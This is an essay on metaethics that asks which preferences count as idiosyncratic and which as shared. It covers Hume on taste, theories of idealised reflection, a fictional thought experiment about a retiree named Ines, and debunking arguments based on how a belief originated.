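# Idiosyncratic and shared preferences: which values to discount, and what agreement shows

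## What makes a preference idiosyncratic

An idiosyncratic preference is one that a person holds because of contingent features such as their mood, body or childhood, and that other people need not share. A taste for one brand of whisky is an example. A shared preference is one that people with different moods, bodies and histories have in common, and the wish to avoid severe pain comes close to being one. The distinction belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what, if anything, makes claims about value true. It causes more difficulty when people rank outcomes for the world than when they choose a whisky. A person who thinks one future better than another may have noticed something that anyone would care about on reflection, or may only be expressing a temperament, and the two can feel the same to that person.

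### What a preference is

A preference ranks one outcome above another and tends to guide choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferences are subjective, because they belong to an agent, and comparative, because they set one item against another. "Ana prefers peace to victory" is therefore a claim about Ana, and it leaves open whether peace is better.

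Choices are a poor guide to preferences, though some economists have tried to define preference through choice alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Presumably she likes apples just as much in both cases. People also prefer one lottery prize to another without ever being able to choose which they win. The definition uses the word "disposed" because a person can rank options without being able to choose between them.

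Many preferences are only for means to something else. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste probably does so because they believe fluoride prevents cavities, and would drop the preference if they stopped believing that. Two people who disagree about toothpaste may both want healthy teeth and differ only about which toothpaste protects them. So a difference over means is weak evidence of idiosyncrasy. The interesting cases are preferences for something for its own sake, which remain when there are no beliefs about consequences left to correct. Followers of the Scottish philosopher David Hume hold that reason cannot fault such a preference unless it clashes with the person's other preferences, while their opponents think reason can fault it even without a clash.

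Preferences also differ in whose good they serve. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues that a desire has four parts, written D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*): the agent *A* who has it, the state of affairs *x* that the agent wants, the strength *s* of the desire, and the target *t* for whose sake the agent wants it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the agent, state of affairs and strength can be the same in both cases. Other desires have no particular person as their target. Someone may want a war to end, or beauty to exist, for no one's sake or for the sake of the world.

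Barrett needs the fourth part for a theory of welfare, because a traveller who chats with a sick stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger cured does not seem better off when the cure works. The distinction also bears on idiosyncrasy. A preference for certain pyjamas affects one person, but an equally personal preference about how the whole world should look would affect everybody if its owner had the power to act on it. One cannot tell the two kinds apart just by looking at what a person wants, since the father's wish concerns his daughter's life and may still be for himself.

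### Two tests that come apart

One way to test a preference is to ask whether it would survive idealised reflection, an imagined process of correcting a person's preferences with full information, consistency and calm thought. Another is to ask whether people with different moods, bodies and histories share it. A preference can pass either test and fail the other, so reflection does not always remove personal preferences and leave the shared ones.

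| | Shared | Not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives reflection** | The wish that suffering stop | Devotion to one craft |
| **Fails reflection** | Neglect of the number of victims | The irritation of a bad morning |

The entries are plausible guesses about how reflection would affect these preferences. Most people want most suffering to end, though there are exceptions. Barrett remarks in passing that people with a retributive streak want wrongdoers to suffer for what they did. But learning more about suffering, or thinking about it more calmly, gives most people no obvious reason to stop wanting it to end.

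A violin maker may learn everything about other careers, think it over for a year, and still rank making violins first, without supposing that anyone else should. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, calls this sort of relation to value properly idiosyncratic. People differ in such things, and it seems right that they should. Neither the violin maker nor a neighbour who would hate the work has made a mistake.

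The lower left of the table shows a pattern that many people have and few would defend. They feel about as strongly about a disaster that kills two hundred people as about one that kills two thousand, so they rank preventing the larger one barely above preventing the smaller. One might call this a failure to take in the numbers more than a preference, but it still guides choices, such as where to send money. It tends to look bad to the people who have it once they compare the two disasters directly. If so, a survey that found near-universal agreement here would have found a common error. In the bad morning example, a man who slept four hours may want a slow colleague dismissed when he thinks about it at nine o'clock and be embarrassed by the thought at noon, and his colleagues never shared the wish.

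Both entries in the right-hand column are idiosyncratic by the definition above, but only one looks like something its owner should get rid of.

### Four sources

Preferences that depend on contingent facts depend on facts of several kinds, and the kinds behave differently under the two tests.

Mood varies within one person, often within a day. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, counts being in the mood for jazz rather than classical music among matters of mere taste, where a passing inclination is reason enough to choose one record over another. Hunger and similar bodily states vary on the same timescale. Feeding behaviour tracks blood sugar and sexual behaviour tracks hormones, though people can often resist these urges. Idealised reflection deals with mood more directly than with the other three sources, because calm is part of its definition. The philosopher Richard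 Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes a person's ideally considered preferences as those the person would have after thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, "in a calm mood", and with no errors of reasoning. This definition doesn't require people to set aside the influence of their body or upbringing.

Individual biology is a steadier source of idiosyncratic preferences. Kirwin mentions height, the senses and body type, and suggests that an unusually acute ear may help to explain why someone loves classical music. Such a preference can last a lifetime, however much the person reflects on it, so they may easily mistake it for something more than personal.

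Preferences that come from human biology are a difficult case. Humans like sweetness, fear falling, and care more for their own children than for a stranger's, partly because of how their ancestors evolved. These dispositions are contingent, since evolution could have taken another course, but nearly all humans have them. Preferences with this source will therefore pass the sharing test when only humans are compared. They are not idiosyncratic by the definition above, which concerns features that distinguish one person from others. But they are a problem for anyone who hopes that agreement will reveal what is good independently of human nature, because asking more humans will not remove their influence.

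Life history covers everything that happens to a person, including the influence of culture, parents, class, habits, the music played at home, and friends whose tastes they copy. Some of these experiences change what a person cares about, and those changes do not always feel arbitrary. Kirwin, for example, once saw only big red squares in Mark Rothko's paintings, and describes coming to like them as seeing a depth that had been there all along. A million people can have the same preference because the same schools taught it to them, so the definition of a shared preference requires agreement across different histories, not just among many people in one country.

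The sources mix. Aging, for example, changes the body and adds experience, and nobody can say exactly how much of a fifty-year-old's taste for quiet evenings comes from each.

### Hume on blameless differences

*Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume's 1757 essay, is an early and remarkably full treatment of this question as it applies to poetry. It starts from two common-sense views that conflict. The first is the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. This fits Hume's own view that beauty lies in the mind that contemplates a thing, since a feeling, unlike a belief, can't be wrong about a fact outside itself. The second is that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as a mountain. Hume wants a standard that allows for the second view without denying that taste rests on feeling.

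Hume concludes that the true standard of taste and beauty is the "joint verdict" of good judges, whom he identifies by five marks: strong sense, delicacy of feeling, practice in the art, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine, and both call it good, except that one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. To avoid prejudice, a critic who judges a work meant for the public must forget, as far as possible, his "individual being" and his "peculiar circumstances", including any friendship or quarrel with the author. Hume also asks for serenity and attention, and points out that a man with a fever would not insist on his own palate as a judge of flavours.

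This list already contains most of the reflection test, and the joint verdict adds a version of the sharing test that counts only qualified judges. The evidence Hume trusts most is agreement among people with very different histories. Homer, for example, pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* recounts that critics of the essay suspect it of circularity. If the best works are those that good judges admire, and good judges are those who admire the best works, neither definition explains the other. The five marks of a good judge break the circle, because one can look for them without first knowing which poems are good. But somebody must then decide who is delicate enough and who is unprejudiced. Hume replies that these are questions of fact, open to argument and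 evidence like any other. That is fair, but the wine drinkers had a key to settle the matter, and readers of poetry seldom have comparable evidence. Hume himself shows how hard it is to meet the last mark, freedom from prejudice, when he dismisses the Koran in the same essay as a "wild and absurd performance".

Hume thinks good judges still differ for two reasons: their individual temperaments, and the manners and opinions of their age and country. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, because younger readers have warm passions and respond to love poetry, while older readers like reflections on the conduct of life. One person prefers the sublime and another the tender. Audiences enjoy characters who resemble people they know, so comedy is hard to enjoy in another age or country. In ordinary disagreements, Hume says, one can usually find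 a defect in somebody, such as prejudice or lack of practice, that gives a reason to approve one taste over the other. When the difference comes from temperament or situation and neither side has a defect, there is no such reason, so both sides are blameless and no standard can settle the difference.

Hume puts two limits on this tolerance. A critic who goes from preferring one style to condemning all the others has made a mistake, however innocent the preference was. Hume also thinks readers should forgive an old poem its strange customs, such as princesses who fetch water from the spring, but not cruelty that the poet describes without disapproval.

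Hume had drawn the moral counterpart of the distinction a few years before in *Conclusion*, the closing section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He observes that a man who calls another his enemy or rival speaks from his own situation, whereas a man who calls another vicious expects his hearers to agree and must take up a point of view he shares with them. Hume adds that one man's ambition is not another's. All ambitious people want their own success, yet the same event will not satisfy any two of them. Preferences can thus be alike in form without being shared, since they may rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. By contrast, Hume thinks that humanity, by which he means concern for other people's good, responds to the same objects in everyone.

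Scholars still disagree about whether Hume's true critics would ever differ. Some read them as ideal figures who always agree, others as real people with unavoidable leanings, and the passage on Ovid and Horace seems to support the second reading. Hume does not treat the species separately. He takes the common structure of the human mind as the foundation of the standard of taste, much as daylight and a healthy eye fix what counts as an object's true colour. He has no need to ask whether that structure is one more contingent influence, because he never claims that beauty exists apart from minds like ours.

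### Realism and subjectivism

Value realism is the view that some things are good whatever anyone's attitudes to them, even after reflection. As Kirwin describes this view, people discover value in the world rather than produce it by caring. Subjectivism is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes people have or would have on reflection. Sobel's formulation, which concerns reasons for action, is that all of a person's reasons are grounded in that person's own favouring attitudes, perhaps after idealised deliberation.

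Realists and subjectivists have trouble explaining different cases in the table. If the violin maker and the neighbour are both looking at value that is already there, a realist has to explain why they do not see the same thing. Many realists concede, as Thomas Nagel does, that optional pursuits get their value from our interest in them. Kirwin instead says that people differ in which real values they are equipped to appreciate. A subjectivist can easily explain the violin maker's preference but has more trouble with the wish that suffering stop, since many people feel sure that everyone has a reason to be decent, even those who don't care.

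Both views leave two questions open. The first is how to sort preferences in practice, since nobody can fully carry out idealised reflection, and a person's moods, body and history all affect their preferences at once. The second is what agreement shows, since reflective people who arrive at the same ranking may have found something good, or may only share the same nature or the same mistake.

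## Testing a preference by reflection

To test whether a preference would survive reflection, we start with a person's current preferences, which may conflict, and their current beliefs, which may be false. We then decide what to correct and work out how the person would rank the same outcomes after the correction. The preference passes if it is still in the new ranking. Realists and subjectivists can both use this test. A realist will treat the new ranking as evidence about what is good, while many subjectivists hold that a person's new ranking makes things good for that person.

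Most versions of the test apply some mix of four corrections. The first is to correct mistakes of fact. A man who wants his brother's firm to fail because he believes the brother cheated him may stop wanting it once he reads the accounts. The second is vivid acquaintance, or grasping what an outcome would be like for the people in it. Someone may know the death toll of a famine and still rank a new opera house above preventing the next famine, until they spend a week in a village that has run out of food. The third is consistency. A voter who ranks clean rivers above cheap power, cheap power above full employment, and full employment above clean rivers will vote for three changes of policy in turn, pay for each, and end up where she began. The fourth is calm. A man who has slept only four hours may want a colleague dismissed, and no longer want it once he has rested.

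These corrections work in different ways. Facts and experience give a person something new to respond to. Consistency only requires the voter to give up one of her three rankings, but doesn't determine which one. Calm adds no information. It is one state of mind among others, and someone has to decide to trust it more than the rest.

### Four versions of the test

Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed judging acts by the reactions of an imaginary "ideal observer" who knows every fact except the ethical ones and can picture all of them vividly at once. The observer has no stake in any particular person or thing, feels no jealousy or other emotion aimed at particular people, and is consistent but otherwise normal. For Firth, to call an act right is roughly to say that any such observer would approve of it, so if two ideal observers reacted differently,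 neither reaction would settle whether the act was right.

Firth wants a standard that holds for everybody, so his ideal observer has no personal ties. This rules out a mother's wish that her own son should get the prize. The observer is otherwise normal, so it keeps ordinary human nature. Without a condition like this, it would be hard to say why a being that knew everything would react to anything.

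In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests an actual person's desires through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which doesn't require a therapist. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counts a desire that survives this as rational. A rich woman, for example, might hoard money because she went hungry as a child. If she pictured her bank balance every time she felt the urge to hoard, the urge might fade, and Brandt would then count it as irrational.

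However, Brandt counts a desire as irrational only so far as the exercise "would actually diminish it", in a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. If no amount of thinking could shift the woman's fear, it would pass the test. Piper objects that Brandt cannot separate desires that would actually fade from desires that would conceivably fade, since the therapy is hypothetical either way. That seems too quick. Whether a glass would break if someone dropped it is a different question from whether one can imagine it breaking, even though both are hypothetical. The bigger problem with Brandt's rule is that the more thoroughly a desire has been conditioned, the more likely it is to pass.

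In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the adviser is the same person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. What counts is what the adviser would want the actual person to want, rather than what the adviser wants, because the two have different needs. A 2013 post that the pseudonymous writer crazy88 co-authored gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. The adviser already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would want the actual person to do it.

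Railton does not try to remove a person's body or history. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes him as seeking an account of a person's good that is not "intolerably alienating", so that whatever is good for someone has to connect with what that person could care about. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), starts from the similar thought that the goals used to judge how well a life went should not be completely foreign to the person living it. Loeb (1995) criticises these theories in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* but calls the attraction of such a link undeniable. Mood is more complicated, because Railton's adviser may be calm and still treat the actual person's gloom as a fact about the situation.

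John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) starts with competent judges rather than a superhuman figure. These are people of ordinary intelligence and knowledge who listen to reasons, know their own leanings and try to allow for them, and can imagine other people's interests sympathetically. Rawls uses only their considered judgements. A considered judgement concerns a real conflict of interests, follows a careful look at the facts, and comes from someone who neither gains nor suffers by it. The judge feels sure of it without having worked it out from a principle, and other competent judges reach it in similar cases at other times. Rawls then looks for principles that would lead to the same judgements.

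Rawls's procedure deals with disputes between people, so it doesn't apply directly to a preference about the future of the world. We have to ask instead whether competent judges would still rank one outcome above the other if they had nothing to gain from it. Rawls also requires the judges to agree, so his version already includes part of the sharing test, as Hume's joint verdict did.

| | Mood | Individual biology | Species biology | Life history |
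|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firth** | Mostly out | Mostly out | Stays in | Personal ties out, ordinary leanings may stay |
| **Brandt** | Mostly out | Stays in | Stays in | Out only where facts can undo it |
| **Railton** | Out where it causes error | Stays in | Stays in | Stays in, minus false beliefs |
| **Rawls** | Mostly out | Out where judges differ | Stays in | Out where judges differ |

The differences follow from the philosophers' aims. Brandt and Railton ask what is good for a particular person, who would have little left to want without their own body and past. Firth and Rawls want a standard for settling disputes, and one party's temperament doesn't help to settle them.

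None of the four removes what all humans have in common, and probably no one could. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's 1994 claim that the limits these theories idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A being that never tired and could not die might see no point in resting or hurrying. So a preference can pass all these tests and still be one that only humans would have.

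### One person, eight runs

Nobody can tell from a single reflection what its result depended on, but comparing several would help. Suppose that Ines, a retired engineer with a fortune to leave, reflects eight times on what she wants for the world. Each time she has the same genes, gets the same facts and hears the same arguments in full. The reflections differ in whether she is cheerful or gloomy (though always calm), whether she hears the case for helping people alive now before or after the case for helping future generations, and whether she grew up in a town or on a farm. Nobody could run this experiment, because Ines has only one childhood, so the results in the table are fictional.

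| Run | Mood | Case she heard first | Childhood | Preferences that appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheerful | People now | Town | People now, concert hall |
| 2 | Cheerful | People now | Farm | People now, wild valley |
| 3 | Cheerful | Future people | Town | None of these |
| 4 | Cheerful | Future people | Farm | Wild valley, concert hall |
| 5 | Gloomy | People now | Town | People now, caution |
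| 6 | Gloomy | People now | Farm | People now, wild valley, caution, concert hall |
| 7 | Gloomy | Future people | Town | Caution |
| 8 | Gloomy | Future people | Farm | Wild valley, caution |

In all eight runs Ines also ranks ending a painful disease above putting up a monument. Her mood, the order of the arguments and her upbringing make no difference to this preference, which is some reason to trust it. It could still come from something that was the same in every run, such as her genes, her being human, the century she lives in, or a mistake in the facts she received. And since all eight runs are of Ines, they don't show whether different people would reach the same result.

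She would rather keep a valley wild than settle it, but only in the four runs where she grew up on a farm, so the preference is idiosyncratic. It has also survived every correction, as the violin maker's devotion to the craft would, so she needn't be embarrassed by it, but she loses a reason to expect people from towns to share it. The pattern would be the same whether the farm gave her a mere attachment or taught her to notice something about valleys that children in towns miss.

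Caution here means ranking a safe, modest future above a gamble on a splendid one, and it appears in the four gloomy runs. Ines should probably not sign anything on a gloomy day, since the will is going to remain in force after the mood passes. However, the table doesn't show which mood leads to the better judgment, because she might overestimate the gamble's risks when gloomy or overlook them when cheerful.

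Ines's preference for helping people alive now is harder to defend. It appears whenever she heard their case first and never when she heard it second. She had heard the same arguments by the end of each run, and there seems to be little reason to give the first one more weight. Unlike her farm childhood, the order of two talks is not part of who she is. This suggests that the arguments leave her without a settled preference on this question.

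She ranks a concert hall above a library in runs 1, 4 and 6, which have no mood, order or childhood in common. She may be close to indifferent, or her preference may depend on a combination of factors. For example, a preference that came from a town childhood when she was cheerful, and from a farm childhood when she was gloomy, would appear in runs 1, 3, 6 and 8, and no single factor would account for it. Repeating each run several times would help to tell these explanations apart. If she preferred the concert hall every time in run 1 and never in run 3, indifference would be a poor explanation.

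Repetition also guards against false patterns. If a coin flip decided whether a preference appeared in each run, the chance of it appearing in all eight would be 1 in 256. The chance of it appearing in exactly the four runs that share one mood, one order or one childhood would be 6 in 256, or about 1 in 43. So if Ines tested forty random preferences, she should expect about one to seem to depend on just one factor.

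### Whether one person can take in every life

In the example, Ines absorbs everything relevant in each run, but several philosophers doubt that anyone could. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask which post he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. But the same facts can be represented in different ways. Photographs of the beach and a table of commuting times may both be accurate, and they will probably move the professor in different directions. Velleman doubts that any one way of representing the facts is ideal, and if none is, the advice to picture them vividly doesn't determine which post the professor would prefer.

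Rosati (1995) raises two objections to the informed adviser in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. One is that the person may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary double loves it.

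Rosati's other objection is that there may be no such adviser. Choosing between ice creams doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change personality from one to the next, and would then have no personality of its own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible.

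Sobel objected in 1994 that some lives can only be judged by someone who has lived them, and that living one can leave a person unable to judge another. Someone who has had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never had one. One possible solution is for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. It is also unclear which adviser to ask, since the informed self at thirty and the informed self at sixty may disagree. And an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

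Some replies lower the standard the adviser must meet. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments work only against an adviser who knows everything. They would not apply if full information meant all that the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati herself speaks of ordinary conditions in which someone is free of distress and has the available facts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, says Sobel's argument depends on the premise that the adviser must never err, and sees no reason to accept it. One commenter on the piece compares judging lives to defining baldness, where the definition should be allowed to leave some heads unclassified. Gwern also reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis, denied that one must live a life to assess it, since knowing enough about the life might be sufficient.

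Other defenders change the adviser. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* argues against Rosati that a person's motivations include ideals about what sort of person to be. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, an adviser with empathy is not alien to her. The post by crazy88 and a co-author replaces the single adviser with a parliament, in which versions of the person from different times and paths of development vote and bargain. The post concerns coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI's goals on what humanity would want after reflection. The parliament gives the quarrelling advisers a way to reach a decision and doesn't require amnesia, but its authors admit that its members may still look down on ordinary lives and that none of them will have experienced everything.

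The same post distinguishes between defining what is good for someone and finding it out. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, so a single impossible comparison can refute it, whereas a method of finding out only needs to be accurate enough to be useful. Someone who wants to sort her preferences only needs such a method, so Ines can learn that her caution depends on gloom without comparing all possible lives. Velleman's point still applies to her, because even a modest reflection has to present the facts in some form. She could treat the form as a fourth factor, using words in half the runs and pictures in the other half, but she would then need sixteen runs instead of eight.

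### Why a subjectivist would correct anything

All of these replies assume that a corrected preference deserves more trust than an uncorrected one. Enoch (2005), in *Why Idealize?*, argues that subjectivists have no good explanation of why it should. He compares correcting a preference to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because there is a correct time and a watch with a weak battery may not show it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and a new battery could not improve it. Subjectivists who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for that person seem to be in the same position. They could use people's actual desires, but then they would have to accept that marrying a badly matched high-school sweetheart is good for someone who longs to do it. Enoch thinks that subjectivists who correct the desires instead are tinkering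 with the theory to get answers they already believed on other grounds.

Sobel replies that the correction aims at an independent fact about what the option would be like, not a fact about its value. The woman wants marriage as she imagines it, but the marriage she would get is different, so in one sense her desire is not for the marriage on offer. Sobel compares the correction to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate, keep hunger constant and vary the order of the flavours, and they can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. He also denies that subjectivism favours uncorrected desires by default. Travellers who take local advice on where to eat do not find it alien to want a restaurant that meant nothing to them an hour earlier.

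This seems a good answer for facts and vivid acquaintance. It also partly covers mood and order, since toothpaste or hunger can distort how a flavour tastes. But it doesn't cover consistency, because the voter may forecast clean rivers and cheap power accurately and still hold all three of her rankings. It also doesn't explain why a cheerful person's ranking would be better than a gloomy person's when both have the same correct forecasts.

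Enoch also concedes that subjectivists are better placed to defend the correction if they openly propose to revise our ordinary talk about value, which he takes to be realist. Sobel notes that many well-known subjectivists present their theories this way. Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, so neither side regards it as closed. The outcome matters less for sorting preferences, because comparing Ines's runs shows which of her preferences vary with which circumstances even if no run is more authoritative than another.

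### Choosing among corrections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had leaned towards the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for that person. In 2021 he explained why this view may not give a single answer. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which would need a brain as big as a galaxy. Its favourite world might consist of patterns of light that no human could understand. It tells him that choosing a field of happy puppies over this world would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has become a stranger who merely shares his past.

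A smaller case raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. Should his ideal reflection include reading it? He might call the novel brainwashing before he reads it but would say yes afterward. Subjectivists can't settle this by asking whether he is right about value before or after reading it, since on their view the reflection is supposed to determine that.

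Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right idealisation procedure. The first is to find one that is best whatever the person thinks. Full information is the most promising candidate, but it does not settle how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or why to trust calm judgments over heated ones. The second is to choose a procedure based on the person's present attitudes, but those attitudes conflict and may be mistaken. This also gives desires about one's own desires a priority they may not deserve. If a woman wants her colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire, some reason is needed for why the second desire should win. The third is to use whatever procedure the person would choose after idealisation. This is circular, and it is too easy to satisfy, because a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing.

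Carlsmith gives the most natural replies himself. Different procedures might lead to much the same values, or at least to values that overlap a good deal. He expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks, and this is enough to make brick-eating a mistake for him now. Many useful concepts are vague at the edges, and philosophers who demand an exact procedure may be asking for too much. His own view is that his ideal selves are advisers he can follow or ignore. At some point a person has to choose what to care about, and further reflection can't replace that choice.

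Lukas Gloor's 2022 account of people who put the choice off separates the setting in which they reflect, with its books, helpers and experiments, from the strategy they follow there. Someone with an open-minded strategy keeps considering every view for as long as possible, while someone with a conservative strategy protects the convictions they already have. Gloor thinks most people should avoid both extremes, and that no point in between is right for everyone. Each setting and strategy involves many judgement calls, so someone who reflected again and made them slightly differently might reach a different conclusion.

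A person's values are under-defined, in Gloor's sense, if all the facts about their beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values as theirs. He compares this to athletic fitness. Someone who tries to become as fit as possible will discover that marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies, and that the idea of fitness doesn't determine which to aim for. Some people then find that they want to run marathons, while others stay undecided, and neither group has made a mistake. Gloor thinks morality may be like this in contested areas such as population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be.

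Ines's view about present and future people looks under-defined, since it changes with the order of two arguments. Gloor would see this as a problem mainly if Ines would have reflected differently had she known it could happen. If she had avoided forming convictions because she expected the correct answer to appear, she could reasonably decide to commit herself earlier on learning that it might not. Someone who already has firm convictions risks losing them to an arbitrary turn in her thinking if she keeps reflecting open-mindedly. This does not justify protecting every conviction, because people can be firm about a subject they know well or one they have never examined, and they may find it hard to tell which is true of them.

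### Extrapolation distance

Bostrom's draft *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) uses the term "extrapolation distance" for roughly how much one idealises people's actual attitudes. On his account, a community's norms are the rules that describe how people would respond to an act if one idealised their actual responses slightly. If the neighbours condemn someone only because they have confused her with her sister, she has broken no norm. This small correction is worthwhile because it yields a simpler and more predictable pattern, and because she can often bring it about by explaining the mix-up. Larger corrections are usually no help to her. The neighbours might forgive her if they became much cleverer and reflected for a million years, but she can't make that happen, and they will punish her in the meantime.

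Bostrom suggests that similar processes occur within an individual, so the idea also applies to Ines, though not all of his reasons do. She is testing her own preferences, so she has no bucket to fear. But she also faces the problem that the results of reflection are harder to predict the further it goes. She can predict fairly well what she would want after a night's sleep or a corrected fact, less well what she would want after a year of reading and travel, and hardly at all what she would want after a thousand years in an enlarged mind. Carlsmith's galaxy-sized adviser is at the far end of this scale, where neither Ines nor anyone she knows could check whether the reflection had gone wrong.

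Stopping early can also leave a bad preference in place. A slave owner in 1800 could have been calm, consistent and well informed by the standards of his neighbours, and his preference for keeping slaves might have easily passed a short test. For the test to do him much good, he would have had to live as a slave for a month, or at least listen seriously to people who had. That is far from how he usually thought, but he could have understood each step without a superhuman mind. Norlin's limit, everything the person is capable of knowing, would include what he learned this way.

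Ines does not need to decide in advance how much reflection a preference must survive. For each preference, she can note how much correction it would take to change it. She can drop the preference now if correcting one fact is enough. But she has little reason to give it up today if changing it would take a thousand years of study by a mind whose reasoning she could not follow.

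## Testing a preference by what caused it

Instead of asking how much reflection it would take to change her wish for a wild valley, Ines could ask where the wish came from, and whether that source has anything to do with valleys being worth keeping. People often put this question to each other unkindly, as when a woman tells her brother that he only supports a policy because their father did. The reasoning behind it is an origin argument, an argument that a value deserves less trust because of what caused it. It has four steps:

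1. A person favours outcome A over outcome B because of some factor F.
2. F has no bearing on whether A is better than B.
3. With a different factor in place of F, the person would have favoured B.
4. So the person should trust the preference for A less.

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, distinguishes evidence that a belief is false from evidence that its grounds are untrustworthy. Origin arguments provide the second kind. A scientist who learns that someone doctored the data behind a hypothesis has lost a reason to believe it, but the hypothesis may still be true. Similarly, if an origin argument succeeds against Ines, she has less reason to think the wild valley better, but no new reason to think the settled valley better.

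The first step is also compatible with having good reasons for the preference. Mogensen points out that one event can have several explanations that don't compete. The First World War broke out both because of an assassination and because of a network of alliances. Similarly, Ines may want the valley wild both because she grew up on a farm and because she knows how much lives there.

### Cohen's choice of university

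In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences true because of how the world is. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

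Cohen's case is hard to handle because everyone is in his position about something. Vavova (2016) points out in *Irrelevant Influences* that irrelevant factors influence so many beliefs that, if they always made a belief irrational, hardly any beliefs would be rational. But some of these influences are pernicious. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could simply consider it lucky that their upbringing had led them to it. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though facts about hypnotists are not facts about Maine.

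George Sher narrows the argument in *But I Could Be Wrong* (2001) by adding the condition that people actually disagree. He argues that the authority of our moral judgements is in doubt because a different upbringing would have given us different judgements and, in addition, people hold many incompatible moral views. Empirical beliefs are mostly safer. Sher would have blamed diseases on spirits if he had grown up in a society that did, but this doesn't bother him, because that society lacks evidence he has and he can see why his own background is better. When thoughtful people have weighed the same evidence differently, as they have on why poverty passes from parents to children, he thinks both sides should be diffident.

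Sher also observes that a cause can seem unrelated to the truth and still be connected to it. Children who learn arithmetic by rote are given no reasons for it, and would have believed something else if their teachers had given them something else to memorise. But the teachers chose this material because there are good reasons to accept it. A preference that a child absorbs from her parents might have a similar history, if her parents or grandparents had learned something from experience. This is much harder to check for a preference than for a multiplication table.

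### Whether the trouble is only disagreement

Roger White argued in 2010 that facts about a belief's origins don't undermine it by themselves. On his view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, and how he came to his belief gives him no further reason to worry. White tests this by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the best explanations of why still depend on disagreement.

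Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view, which he calls the Disagreement Hypothesis. He considers the objection that some troubling cases seem to involve no disagreement. He also considers the objection that the hypothesis seems to make a person's background irrelevant to whether they should revise a belief. He argues that the hypothesis can accommodate both.

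Vavova thinks White and Mogensen have mistaken something correlated with the trouble for its cause. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but each person who found out would still have a reason for doubt. She also denies that a troubling influence must satisfy the third step of the argument. If evolution had gone differently, it might have stopped at slugs, leaving no alternative humans with alternative beliefs. That wouldn't show that evolution had left our thinking undistorted.

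Her reply seems right, and it matters a lot for shared preferences. If origins were troubling only because of disagreement, a preference that everyone held would pass this test however they came to hold it. Mogensen can answer that the relevant disagreement is with people who happen not to exist, but then the reason to take them seriously seems to be that a suspect process removed them.

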